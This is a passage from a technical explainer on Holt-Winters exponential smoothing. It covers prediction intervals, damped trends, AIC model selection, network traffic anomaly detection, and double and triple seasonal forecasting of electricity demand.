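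The multiplicative form has no ARIMA equivalent because it multiplies and divides its components, while ARIMA models only add weighted values and errors. Gardner recalls that in 1985 many forecasters dismissed exponential smoothing either as a special case of ARIMA or as a procedure with no statistical rationale. Neither objection holds for the form that Winters published, which has underlying statistical models outside the ARIMA class.

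### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

A forecast several periods ahead misses for two reasons: the error in the target period itself, and the errors before it, which will have moved the components in the meantime. In the additive form, an error changes the forecast j periods later by cⱼ times its size, where

cⱼ = α + jβ′, plus γ′ if j is a multiple of m

The level contributes α to the response weight, the trend contributes β′ for each period ahead, and the seasonal index contributes γ′ only when the same position in the cycle returns. With parameters of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the weight four periods ahead is c₄ = 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is why an error of 8 units raised the forecast a year ahead by 8.8 in the earlier result.

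The error of a forecast h periods ahead is therefore

εₜ₊ₕ + c₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + c₂εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + cₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁

Because the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of this sum is

σ²(1 + c₁² + c₂² + … + cₕ₋₁²)

In the example, c₁ is 0.6, so the variance two quarters ahead is (1 + 0.36)σ² = 1.36σ². Five quarters ahead, it is (1 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.64 + 1.21)σ² = 3.70σ². If the errors are normal, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. The table shows these intervals for the additive forecasts from the quarterly example, with σ = 10.

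| Quarters ahead | Forecast | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.8 | 1.00σ² | 89.2 to 128.4 |
| 2 | 141.6 | 1.36σ² | 118.7 to 164.5 |
| 3 | 104.4 | 1.85σ² | 77.7 to 131.1 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 2.49σ² | 67.9 to 129.7 |
| 5 | 120.0 | 3.70σ² | 82.3 to 157.7 |
| 8 | 110.0 | 7.35σ² | 56.9 to 163.1 |

Sales of 90 five quarters ahead would therefore not be surprising. The variance rises more between four and five quarters ahead than in the step before or after, because the fifth quarter ahead is another second quarter. By then, the second-quarter index will have been updated with an error that is still unknown.

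A common shortcut for a forecast h periods ahead multiplies the one-step standard deviation by √h. Gardner calls this wrong except for a random walk, a series whose best forecast is its latest value. With simple exponential smoothing and α = 0.3, the shortcut makes the interval five periods ahead almost twice as wide as it should be. In the quarterly example, the interval is too wide at five quarters. At twelve quarters it is about 14% too narrow, because the shortcut leaves out the growing effect of errors in the trend.

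The variance formula can be derived without assuming an ETS model. In *Prediction intervals for the Holt-Winters forecasting procedure* (1990), Yar and Chatfield derived intervals for the additive form, and Gardner notes that they assumed only that one-step errors are uncorrelated. Their variance is the same as that of the equivalent ARIMA model. In *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models* (2001), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues found that a smoothing method with an ARIMA equivalent also has a state space model, the general type to which ETS belongs, with the same variance. Forecasters can check past one-step errors for correlation. If errors tend to follow errors of the same sign, the formula gives intervals of the wrong width, and the point forecasts can also be improved.

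### Intervals for the multiplicative form

In the multiplicative form, the width of the interval also depends on the season. Suppose the relative error in the quarterly example has a standard deviation of 10%. The forecast for the busy third quarter, two quarters ahead, is 147.4, with a standard deviation of about 17 units. The forecast for the quieter fourth quarter, three quarters ahead, is 104.8, with a standard deviation of about 14. The later forecast has the narrower interval because its seasonal factor is lower.

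Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space*, models, derived exact variances for 15 common ETS models, and simpler approximations for the more complicated ones. Simulation avoids the algebra and works for any of the models:

1. Start from the latest level, trend and seasonal indices.
2. Draw a random error for the next period, either from a normal distribution or from the past relative errors.
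3. Calculate the observation that this error produces, and update all the components with it.
4. Repeat until the simulated series reaches the required horizon.
5. Generate several thousand such series, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% in each period.

Bootstrapping, which draws the simulated errors from past errors, removes the need to assume a normal distribution. Simulation also gives intervals for totals, such as demand over a three-month delivery time, by adding up the months in each simulated series. Adding up the limits of the monthly intervals gives the wrong interval for the total, because high and low months partly cancel.

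*Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a book chapter on these models, recommends simulation for the classes without convenient formulas. It notes that some models have infinite forecast variances, although this usually does not matter at short or medium horizons. Percentiles can still be calculated from a simulation when the variance is infinite.

### Why the intervals are often too narrow

A nominal 95% prediction interval often contains fewer than 95% of the actual values. One cause is that programs estimate σ from errors on the fitting data, and Gardner writes that errors on later data are usually much larger. Another is that the formulas treat the fitted smoothing parameters as if they were the true ones. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, developed intervals that allow for sampling error in the parameters. But allowing for sampling error does not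 account for changes in the seasonal pattern that the model does not describe.

Extreme errors are also more common than a normal distribution implies. Gardner therefore expected normal intervals from ETS models to be too narrow, and he reports that even simulated intervals were too narrow on data from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions. He proposed measuring the fitted errors separately at each horizon and applying Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A 95% interval then extends 4.5 standard deviations from the forecast instead of 2. On the M1 data, the share of values inside these intervals was very close to the target. Chatfield objected that the intervals are sometimes too wide to be useful in practice.

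A forecaster can detect both problems by holding back some data. If 95% intervals contain only 85% of the later observations, the forecaster can widen them until they contain 95%. This is crude, but it corrects for all the causes at once. The check needs many forecasts, because out of 20 observations only one should fall outside the intervals on average.

### The damped trend

Long horizons expose a weakness in the point forecasts too. Holt-Winters extends the current trend indefinitely, although growth in sales rarely continues at the same pace for years. Gardner and McKenzie proposed in 1985 to let the trend fade. Their method multiplies the trend by a damping factor φ, between 0 and 1, in every period:

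ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φbₜ₋₁

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ + sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The seasonal equation stays the same. In the multiplicative form, the forecast is the sum of the level and the damped trend, multiplied by the seasonal factor. With φ = 1, these are the ordinary Holt-Winters equations.

Suppose the level is 500 and the trend is 5 units a month. With φ = 0.9, the projected level rises by 4.5 units in the first month, 4.05 in the second and about 3.6 in the third. The total rise never exceeds φ/(1 − φ) = 9 times the trend, or 45 units.

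| Months ahead | No damping | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505.0 | 504.9 | 504.5 |
| 3 | 515.0 | 514.4 | 512.2 |
| 12 | 560.0 | 552.7 | 532.3 |
| 24 | 620.0 | 594.1 | 541.4 |
| Limit | none | 745.0 | 545.0 |

Damping hardly affects next month's forecast, but it lowers the forecast for two years ahead by 79 units when φ is 0.9. If the growth continues, that forecast will be 79 units too low. Programs therefore usually fit φ along with the other parameters. Some ETS software starts damping only at the second step, so its forecast here would rise by 5 units in the first step and approach a limit of 550. Gardner saw no statistical reason for delaying the damping.

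Damping also limits the effect of a badly estimated trend. With the converted parameters 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, an error of 10 units changes the forecast eleven quarters later by 16 units without damping and by about 11 units with φ = 0.9.

The best evidence for the damped trend in practice comes from a US Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items. Gardner simulated nine years of daily demand and compared four non-seasonal methods by how long customers waited for out-of-stock items. The damped trend gave the shortest delays at every level of inventory investment. At a typical investment of $420 million, it shortened the delay by six days, or 19%, compared with simple exponential smoothing, the Navy's method at the time. The study cost $150,000, and managers chose to use the improvement to reduce inventory by $30 million while keeping the old delay.

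Gardner concluded in 2005 that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. The reason it works so well is less clear. In a test by Tashman and Kruk, the damped trend did better on series with strong trends than on those for which selection rules had recommended it. It seems to help more by keeping forecasts from extending a mistaken trend too far than by describing how growth fades.

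### Automatic selection

A firm with thousands of series cannot choose a model for each by hand. R-universe counts 30 possible ETS models: two types of error, five of trend (none, additive, multiplicative, and damped versions of the last two) and three of season. Choosing the one with the smallest errors on past data would favour complicated models, since extra parameters always allow a closer fit. An information criterion adds a penalty for them. The most common one, Akaike's (AIC), is

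AIC = −2 log L + 2k

Here L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the model, and k is the number of fitted parameters and starting values. The program fits every suitable model and keeps the one with the lowest AIC. If the errors are additive and normally distributed, −2 log L equals n times the logarithm of the mean squared one-step error, plus a constant, where n is the number of observations.

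An additive monthly season adds 12 to k, for eleven free starting indices and γ, which raises the penalty by 24. With five years of data (60 observations), the seasonal model has the lower AIC only if it reduces the mean squared error by more than 33%, because 60 × log(0.67) is about −24. With ten years of data, a reduction of 18% is enough. A forecaster using AIC may therefore leave a weak seasonal pattern out of the model for a short series and include it once more data have arrived.

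The additive and multiplicative forms have the same number of parameters, so choosing between them by AIC means choosing the one with the higher likelihood. Gardner considers the ability to distinguish between them an advantage over older selection rules. The likelihoods must refer to the same data, so an AIC for log sales cannot be compared with one for sales unless the program adjusts for the transformation.

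One of the older rules for choosing a method, by Gardner and McKenzie, differences the series in several ways and picks the method that corresponds to the version with the lowest variance. On the M1 data, it chose a method simpler than a damped trend about 40% of the time and was slightly more accurate than using a damped trend for every series. But when Taylor applied it to the monthly M3 series, it classified some noisy series as having no trend although they clearly had one.

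Automatic selection sometimes picks the wrong model, which adds forecast error. Hyndman simulated series for which simple exponential smoothing is optimal, then used the AIC to choose among several ARIMA models, including the correct one. The forecasts were significantly worse than those of simple smoothing. Selection among ETS models carries the same risk, and on the 1,001 series of the M1 competition it was less accurate on average than using a damped trend for every series. A firm should therefore test automatic selection against a single default method on its own data.

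### An alarm for unusual network traffic

The same equations can also help detect problems. Brutlag (2000), in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, built the additive form into RRDtool, a free program that stores and graphs network measurements. His employer, WebTV, had over a million subscribers and too many series for technicians to watch. Fixed limits, such as an alarm at 80% of capacity, miss traffic that would be normal at 6 pm but is strange at 3 am.

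Traffic also varies much more at busy times than at night, so Brutlag smoothed the size of the errors separately for each time of day:

dₜ = γ|yₜ − ŷₜ| + (1 − γ)dₜ₋ₘ

This is a seasonal update applied to absolute errors, with the same γ. With a reading every five minutes and a daily cycle, m is 288, so the program stores 288 seasonal indices and 288 typical deviations. The normal band for the next reading is

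ŷₜ ± δdₜ₋ₘ

where δ is usually between 2 and 3. If the typical deviation at 3 am is 2 megabits per second and δ is 2, a reading more than 4 megabits from the forecast counts as a violation. At 6 pm, when the typical deviation might be 15, the limit would be 30.

The band is narrower than one that uses the standard deviation with the same δ, because the average absolute error is smaller. With normal errors and a δ of 2, about 11% of ordinary readings fall outside the band, or about 32 a day. Brutlag therefore did not raise an alarm at every violation. RRDtool's default settings require seven violations among the last nine readings. If errors were independent, ordinary traffic would meet that condition about once every 170,000 readings, or every year and a half. Real errors tend to come in runs, so false alarms are more frequent. The rule also delays the alarm by at least half an hour and misses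 shorter disturbances.

Brutlag chose the smoothing parameters according to how much weight recent observations should carry. An α of 0.28 gives the last 45 minutes 95% of the weight in the level. β can be at most 0.0024 if the last day is to carry less than half the weight in the trend. If α is large, the level soon follows the abnormal traffic, and the readings return to the band while the fault persists. A serious incident also widens the band at the same time the next day. With γ = 0.1, an error of 50 raises a typical deviation from 5 to 9.5.

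Brutlag's example is a link between two data centres on 31 May 2000. Traffic rose in the early morning and again in the early afternoon, and stayed outside the band for about two hours each time. The morning rise followed a planned shutdown, and Brutlag said the rest of the day's traffic might have had the same cause, in which case the alarm would be false for the technician. He saw the method as a way to choose which graphs a person should look at. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, which applied quality-control charts to Holt-Winters errors on an internet provider's main network, reached a similar conclusion. Detection was good with suitable settings, but whether the anomalies mattered to the operator depended mainly on which traffic was being measured.

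### Forecasting whole distributions

Some series have a set of values for each period, such as the number of passengers at every subway station in a given hour. Forecasting only the average would not show whether the busiest stations are getting busier. Matsubara, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended simple exponential smoothing to such data in *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting*, and Jiang and colleagues added trend and seasonality in their distributional Holt-Winters method.

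The idea is easiest to see with quantiles, the values below which given shares of the stations lie. Suppose the expected 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 10, 20 and 60 passengers, and the observed ones, after removing the seasonal effect, are 14, 30 and 100. With α = 0.5, the new level is the distribution with quantiles 12, 25 and 80. Each quantile moves halfway to the observed value, as a single number would in ordinary smoothing.

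Trend and season become rules that assign a new value to every old one, rather than amounts. A rush-hour rule might turn 12 into 15, 25 into 50 and 80 into 240, so busy stations gain more than quiet ones. The rules must be increasing, meaning that a larger value always stays larger. This prevents impossible forecasts, such as a 50% quantile above the 90% quantile, which could occur if each quantile had its own Holt-Winters forecast. The forecast applies the trend rule to the level, then the seasonal rule to the result. If every distribution is a single number and every rule adds a constant, the method reduces to the additive form.

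Jiang and colleagues tested one-step forecasts on hourly ridership at 424 New York subway stations, hourly electricity use by 318 Portuguese customers, and monthly turnover in 133 Australian retail series. They fitted the parameters on earlier years, then measured the average squared difference between forecast and actual quantiles in later years. Retail errors are on a log scale, so errors cannot be compared across the three datasets.

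| Method | Subway, 2019 | Electricity, 2014 | Retail, 2006–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Holt-Winters | 6,491 | 7,937 | 0.0015 |
| Seasonal naive | 42,480 | 24,857 | 0.0043 |
| Average of the same season in the past | 25,566 | 44,964 | 0.6236 |
| Best of four other distributional methods | 120,425 | 22,086 | 0.0163 |

The four other distributional methods have no seasonal component, so the simple seasonal forecasts are the fairer comparison. The new method reduced the error by 64% to 75% relative to the better of these. Part of that gain comes from the new method's use of data from the latest hour or month, while the seasonal naive forecast relies on the same hour a week ago or the same month a year ago. The comparison also lacks ordinary Holt-Winters forecasts of the individual quantiles, which would show how much the more elaborate rules contribute.

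In the subway data, the new method's advantage comes from avoiding large errors. It beat the seasonal naive forecast in only 4,371 of 8,758 hours, just under half, and its median error was only 12% lower. It is useful to a planner for whom a few large errors do more harm than many small ones.

The forecast distribution describes differences between stations, not uncertainty about the forecast. For example, the method may predict that 10% of stations will have more than 240 passengers, but it does not give a range for that figure. Jiang and colleagues leave measuring this uncertainty to later work.

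## Electricity demand and series with several seasonal cycles

Standard Holt-Winters models only one seasonal cycle, but many series recorded every hour or half-hour have two or more. Electricity demand is the example forecasters have studied most. Half-hourly demand has a daily cycle of 48 periods within a weekly cycle of 336, and several years of data also show a yearly cycle. Road traffic and calls to telephone helplines have similar patterns.

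Power companies need demand forecasts up to a day ahead to decide which power stations to run. *Using the Multiplicative Double Seasonal Holt-Winters Method to Forecast Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Franse, 2017) describes the effects of forecast errors in England and Wales. Keeping too many stations on standby wastes money and fuel, while keeping too few can let the supply frequency drop below its normal 50 hertz.

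### What a single cycle misses

With m = 48, the forecast for 9 am on Monday uses the index that the method last updated at 9 am on Sunday. Suppose demand at 9 am is 20% above the level on weekdays and 10% below it at weekends, and the level is correct. If γ is 1, each index repeats the day before, so the Monday forecast is 25% too low and the Saturday forecast 33% too high. If γ is very small, the index stays close to the seven-day average of 1.114, so every weekday forecast is about 7% too low and every weekend forecast about 24% too high.

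The daily pattern of demand also changes at weekends. *A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Dhar, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gives average hourly patterns for Singapore from 2004 to 2022. On Mondays, demand peaked between 2 and 3 pm, about 41% above its low point between 4 and 5 am. On Sundays, it peaked between 8 and 10 pm, only about 22% above the low point.

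With m = 336, Sunday and Monday have separate indices, but the method updates each index only once a week, so with the same γ each one takes seven times as long to adapt as a daily index. The method also updates each index separately, so when earlier sunsets move the evening peak on every day of the week, Monday's observations do not correct Tuesday's indices.

### Taylor's two sets of indices

James Taylor of the University of Oxford combined the two cycles in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003). His method has a daily index D and a weekly index W, and it replaces γ with two smoothing parameters, δ for the day and ω for the week. For half-hourly data, the multiplicative form is

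ℓₜ = α yₜ/(Dₜ₋₄₈Wₜ₋₃₃₆) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Dₜ = δ yₜ/(ℓₜWₜ₋₃₃₆) + (1 − δ)Dₜ₋₄₈

Wₜ = ω yₜ/(ℓₜDₜ₋₄₈) + (1 − ω)Wₜ₋₃₃₆

ŷₜ₊ₕ = (ℓₜ + hbₜ)Dₜ₊ₕ₋₄₈Wₜ₊ₕ₋₃₃₆

The forecast equation holds up to 48 periods ahead. The level equation divides the new observation by both the daily and weekly indices. The daily equation divides the observation by the new level and the old weekly index, so that only the daily effect and noise remain. The weekly equation divides it by the new level and the old daily index, so W is the part of the weekly pattern not captured by the average day. The additive form subtracts the indices and level instead of dividing by them.

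Suppose the level is 35,000 megawatts (MW) with no trend, the daily index for 9 am is 1.1 and the weekly index for 9 am on Sunday is 0.8. The forecast is 35,000 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 30,800 MW, but actual demand is 32,000 MW, 3.9% higher. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.18 and ω = 0.33, the level hardly changes, the daily index rises to 1.108 and the weekly index rises to 0.810.

The forecast for 9 am on Monday shares only the daily index with Sunday, so it rises by 0.7%. The forecast for 9 am the following Sunday shares both indices, so it rises by 2.0%, ignoring any updates in the days between. When α is small, a percentage error in one half-hour changes the forecast for the same time on other days by about δ times that error, and for the same time next week by about δ + ω times that error.

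The method needs 386 starting values: a level, a trend, 48 daily indices and 336 weekly ones. van de Ruitenbeek (2017), in *Short-term electricity demand forecasting in the time domain*, sets out how Taylor obtained them:

1. Take the difference between the average demand of the first two weeks and divide it by 336. Average the result with the mean change from one half-hour to the next in the first week. This is the starting trend.
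2. Subtract 336.5 times the trend from the average of the first two weeks, which gives the level just before the first observation.
3. Divide the observations by a moving average one day long, and average the ratios for each half-hour of the day over the first week. These are the daily indices.
4. Calculate ratios for the 336 half-hours of the week in the same way, and divide each by its daily index. These are the weekly indices.

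The first step has a weakness because the mean half-hourly change over a week depends only on the week's first and last observations; all the others cancel. If these two differ by 1,000 MW, they contribute about 1.5 MW per half-hour, or 500 MW a week, to the starting trend. Fitted values of β are usually close to 0 for electricity demand, so the method hardly corrects a poor starting trend.

### The correction for correlated errors

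If demand is above the forecast at 9 am, it will probably be above the forecast at 9.30 as well, because whatever raised it, such as dark clouds, rarely disappears within half an hour. Taylor therefore added a share of the latest error to each forecast, as Chatfield had done earlier for the standard method:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = (ℓₜ + hbₜ)Dₜ₊ₕ₋₄₈Wₜ₊ₕ₋₃₃₆ + ρʰeₜ

Here eₜ is the one-step error before any correction, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program fits along with the smoothing parameters. With ρ = 0.935, an error of 500 MW adds 468 MW to the forecast half an hour ahead, 223 MW six hours ahead and 20 MW a day ahead.

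The correction changes the other parameters a great deal. de Ruiter (2017), in *Using Exponential Smoothing Methods for Modelling and Forecasting Short-Term Electricity Demand*, fitted the double seasonal method to eight weeks of British data with and without it:

| | α | β | δ | ω | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.831 | 1.000 | – |
| With the correction | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.179 | 0.325 | 0.935 |

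Without the correction, the latest error can affect the next half-hour's forecast only through the level, so α has to be large. But a change in the level shifts all later forecasts by about the same percentage, including those for the next day, when the cause of the error may be long gone. The correction fades over later forecasts, so the level only has to follow slow changes.

The seasonal indices react more strongly to errors with the correction, even though δ and ω fall. The share of the error used to update each index is its parameter multiplied by 1 − α, as with γ in the standard method. This share rises from 10% to 18% for the daily index and from 12% to 32% for the weekly index.

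### Tests on demand in England and Wales

Taylor used 4,032 half-hourly observations of demand in England and Wales from 5 June to 27 August 2000, a period without public holidays. He fitted the methods on the first eight weeks and forecast demand in the last four, from half an hour to a day ahead. The double seasonal method was more accurate than standard Holt-Winters with either cycle alone. It also did better in the more demanding comparison with an ARIMA model that included both cycles.

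Three students at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated parts of the study on the same twelve weeks in 2017. de Ruiter reports these errors half an hour ahead, all with the correction for correlated errors:

| Method | Starting values | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cycle only | 50 | 0.513% |
| Weekly cycle only | 338 | 0.485% |
| Double seasonal, multiplicative | 386 | 0.350% |
| Double seasonal, additive | 386 | 0.341% |
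| Shared pattern for weekdays, additive | 146 | 0.396% |

When demand is 30,000 MW, an error of 0.350% is 105 MW. The double seasonal method reduced the error by 28% compared with modelling the weekly cycle alone. The additive version was slightly more accurate at most horizons, but twelve summer weeks in which the level barely changed are weak evidence of which form would do better over a whole year.

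The method with only a daily cycle is less accurate overall than the table suggests. It treats Sunday and Monday alike, and half an hour ahead, adjusting for the latest forecast error corrects much of the resulting inaccuracy. The adjustment helps less further ahead, and the forecasts become very poor. The method with only a weekly cycle remains usable, but it is less accurate than the double seasonal method at every horizon up to a day.

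The last row of the table comes from an attempt to reduce the number of starting values. In 2008, Hyndman, Gould and others proposed that days with similar patterns could share their indices, and their version outperformed the double seasonal method on a utility's hourly demand and on traffic flows. In de Ruiter's test, Monday to Friday shared one pattern, while Saturday and Sunday each had their own. This removed more than 60% of the starting values, but for forecasts more than 12 hours ahead the errors were almost twice those of the double seasonal method. Weekdays are not similar enough to share one pattern, because demand on Monday follows the weekend pattern until about 6 am, and demand on Friday evening moves back towards it.

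Franse compared the methods with an ARIMA model that had only a weekly cycle. Without the correction for correlated errors, no version of Holt-Winters beat this model. ARIMA models already use past errors, so Holt-Winters is at a disadvantage without the correction. With the correction, the double seasonal method beat the ARIMA model, and the version with only a weekly cycle came close. This test is easier than Taylor's because the ARIMA model lacked a daily cycle, but it shows that the second set of seasonal indices does not explain all of the improvement.

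van de Ruitenbeek tried a different way to describe the two cycles, with sums of sine and cosine waves. With an allowance for correlated errors, these models were almost as accurate as Taylor's method.

### Rio de Janeiro and a longer British series

Twelve summer weeks in one country provide limited evidence for a general claim. *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand* (Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry, 2005) used 30 weeks of hourly demand in Rio de Janeiro from 1996 and 30 weeks of half-hourly demand in England and Wales from 2000. It fitted six methods to the first 20 weeks of each series and tested their forecasts up to a day ahead on the last ten weeks, without refitting.

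The double seasonal method with the correction did best overall. For England and Wales, it had the lowest MAPE at every horizon except those between 6 and 16 hours, where a regression on principal components was more accurate. These components reduce the 48 half-hours of the day to a smaller set of typical patterns. A simple average of the two methods' forecasts was slightly more accurate than either method alone.

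In the Rio data, the clocks went forward an hour two weeks into the test period, and the daily pattern seems to have shifted slightly. Exponential smoothing did particularly well on this series, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to its robustness. This is probably because its updating equations move the seasonal indices towards the new pattern every day, while a fitted regression or ARIMA model keeps the same coefficients. Exponential smoothing's largest errors were also smaller than the regression's.

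The neural network did surprisingly badly. On the Rio data, it was less accurate than even a naive forecast that repeated the demand of the same hour a week earlier, with a correction for correlated errors. Taylor and colleagues do not conclude that neural networks in general perform poorly. They tried one design, trained it on only 20 weeks that mixed weekdays with weekends, and fed its own forecasts back into it to reach longer horizons, which can multiply errors. The success of the corrected naive forecast is easier to generalise. The correction greatly improved that forecast on both series, so a comparison is fair only if every method can use its latest error.

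The fitted parameters differed between the two places:

| | α | β | δ | ω | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, hourly | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| England and Wales, half-hourly | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Both have the small α that comes with the correction. The other values vary more, even within one country. The British δ of 0.32 and ω of 0.15 are nearly the reverse of de Ruiter's 0.18 and 0.33, although her eight weeks of data fall within the same 20-week fitting period. A likely reason is that both indices absorb part of the same error, so different ways of dividing it between them give similar forecasts. Forecasters should therefore not read much into either value alone.

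### Adding the yearly cycle

Over 12 or 30 weeks, the yearly cycle looks like a slow trend, and the level can follow it. Over several years, the daily demand pattern also changes, as the evening peak moves with the sunset and heating gives way to cooling. The double seasonal method adapts to these changes only after they appear in the data. *Triple seasonal methods for short-term electricity demand forecasting* (Taylor, 2010) therefore adds a yearly cycle to this method and two others. On six years of British and French data, the triple seasonal methods were more accurate than the double seasonal ones and a neural network for forecasts up to a day ahead. Combining two of the triple seasonal methods improved accuracy further.

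Arora and Taylor (2014), in *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods*, write the triple seasonal version of Holt-Winters in its error correction form. They apply it to the logarithm of demand, so the indices are additive, and leave out the trend. With A as the yearly index, the error before the correction is

eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + Dₜ₋₄₈ + Wₜ₋₃₃₆ + Aₜ₋₁₇₄₇₂)

The method then adds a fixed share of this error to the level and to each of the three indices. The yearly lag is 17,472 half-hours, which is 52 weeks rather than 365 days, so the yearly index for a Tuesday always comes from an earlier Tuesday. In some years, the lag is 53 weeks for a few weeks around the clock change, presumably so that both weeks fall on the same side of it.

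This version needs 17,857 starting values and several years of data. Each yearly index also starts as little more than a record of demand in one half-hour of the year, taken from one or a few years, so it includes the effects of the weather at the time. If the second week of February was unusually cold last year, this year's forecasts for that week will be somewhat too high if the week turns out mild. The correction for correlated errors removes much of this error at short horizons.

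A Holt-Winters model can include as many as four seasonal cycles. Dhar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Huang and others in which a four-cycle model forecast Singapore's electricity demand for the next half-hour more accurately than a three-cycle model.

### Public holidays

The method forecasts public holidays poorly, and the errors carry over into later forecasts. Suppose that demand on a bank holiday Monday is 15% below the forecast before correction. With δ = 0.18 and ω = 0.33, the daily indices fall by about 2.7%, so Tuesday's forecasts start about 2.7% too low. The forecasts for the following Monday are initially about 7.7% too low, but updates on the days between partly correct this.

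Taylor's early tests avoided the problem of holidays. The twelve-week series had none, and for the longer series Taylor and colleagues replaced holiday demand with smoothed values before fitting. This keeps holidays from distorting the seasonal indices but gives no forecast for the holiday itself. Grid operators usually make that forecast from experience and override the program. Another common shortcut is to treat every holiday as a Sunday, but Arora and Taylor show that New Year's Day, Easter Monday, the spring bank holiday and Christmas Day each have a different daily pattern.

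They changed the triple seasonal method in three ways to include holidays:

- On a holiday, the method leaves the daily and weekly indices unchanged, so these continue to describe normal days.
- The yearly index absorbs the difference between the holiday and a normal day, with its own smoothing parameter for holidays.
- A rule chooses which earlier holiday supplies the yearly index, in place of the fixed lag of 52 weeks.

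Easter shows why the third change is necessary. Good Friday fell on 21 March in 2008 and on 10 April in 2009. A lag of 52 weeks therefore matches Good Friday 2009 with an ordinary Friday, 11 April 2008, and matches the ordinary Friday of 20 March 2009 with Good Friday 2008. A rule that matches each Good Friday with the previous one uses a lag of 55 weeks for 2009. Christmas Day needs a different kind of rule because its date is fixed but its day of the week changes.

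Arora and Taylor fitted this version and three other types of model with the same rules on British data from 2001 to 2008 and tested them on 2009. A combination of two of the rule-based methods gave the most accurate forecasts. However, Arora and Taylor count only 18 special days in a year, 11 of them at the end of December. One test year therefore gives little evidence about any particular holiday, and the eight years of fitting data contain each holiday only eight times.

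The method also requires someone to identify the special days and write the rules. A royal wedding or a national strike has no earlier occurrence to forecast from, so the operator must still use judgement.

### Forecasts without the weather

Cold and heat strongly affect electricity demand, but none of these methods uses temperature data. Taylor and colleagues write that forecasts up to about six hours ahead normally use only past demand. Weather usually changes gradually, so demand in the last half-hour reflects most of the weather that will affect the next few half-hours. They consider weather data critical for forecasts more than a day ahead.

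The forecast horizon matters because the method reacts to the weather only after demand has changed. If a cold front raises demand by 1,000 MW from noon for the rest of the week, forecasts made half an hour ahead miss the entire rise only for the first half-hour, because the next forecast already includes the correction. Forecasts made six hours ahead miss the entire rise for 12 half-hours, and those made a day ahead miss it for 48. A forecaster with a reliable temperature forecast could have included the rise the day before.

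After the front arrives, its effect remains in the forecasts but fades with the horizon. With ρ = 0.98, the British value, the correction adds about 785 of the 1,000 MW to a forecast six hours ahead and roughly 400 MW to one a day ahead. The updated daily index adds about 300 MW more to the day-ahead forecast. If the cold lasts only one day, the index keeps part of this increase, and the forecasts for the next day are too high.

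A program that leaves out the weather needs no half-hourly weather data, and it cannot fail because a temperature is missing or wrong. In Brazil, weather data were often difficult and expensive to obtain, so forecasters also used past demand alone for longer horizons. Where good weather forecasts are available, ignoring them is hard to justify for a forecast a full day ahead, at least in places where heating or air conditioning accounts for much of the demand.

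### Constant indices for forecasts years ahead

To forecast hourly demand five years ahead, a forecaster needs the total demand and a typical pattern for dividing it among the hours, not the latest error or tomorrow's weather. Dhar and colleagues estimate the total from gross domestic product (GDP) by linear regression, then spread it over the hours of the year with fixed indices for the month, the day of the week and the hour of the day. In Holt-Winters terms, all the seasonal smoothing parameters are 0, and the level comes from outside the series.

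This works only if the pattern is stable, so they tested Singapore's data from 2004 to 2022. For each hour of each weekday, they compared the 12 monthly indices of one year with those of another, and widened the permitted difference in steps of 0.001 until statistical tests could rule out a larger difference. They kept the largest of these differences across all pairs of years. Across all hours and weekdays, the deviation was 4.24%.

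| | Correlation of demand with GDP | Forecast horizon | MAPE of hourly forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.99 | Five years | At most 6.87% |
| Belgium | 0.81 | Two years | 6.81% |
| Bulgaria | 0.92 | Two years | 5.64% |

These errors are many times larger than those for forecasts half an hour ahead, but a planner deciding how many power stations to build can accept an error of 7% in a single hour. An operator balancing supply and demand within the hour needs a more accurate forecast.

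Singapore is a favourable case because it is a small equatorial country with no winter, and its electricity demand is very closely linked to GDP. Forecasts for Belgium had about the same error at less than half the horizon. A planner also has to forecast GDP, and any error in that forecast carries over to every hour of the year.

The constant pattern is the greater risk where technology is changing how people use electricity. Rooftop solar panels lower demand on the grid at midday, and electric cars can raise it at night. An index that averages 19 years of data would reflect only about 5% of a change in the latest year, while the double seasonal method, with δ = 0.18, would absorb most of it within two weeks.

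Dhar and colleagues also built their stability results into a short-term model based on exponential smoothing. The model was about as accurate as existing machine learning methods, or more accurate.

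## Air quality

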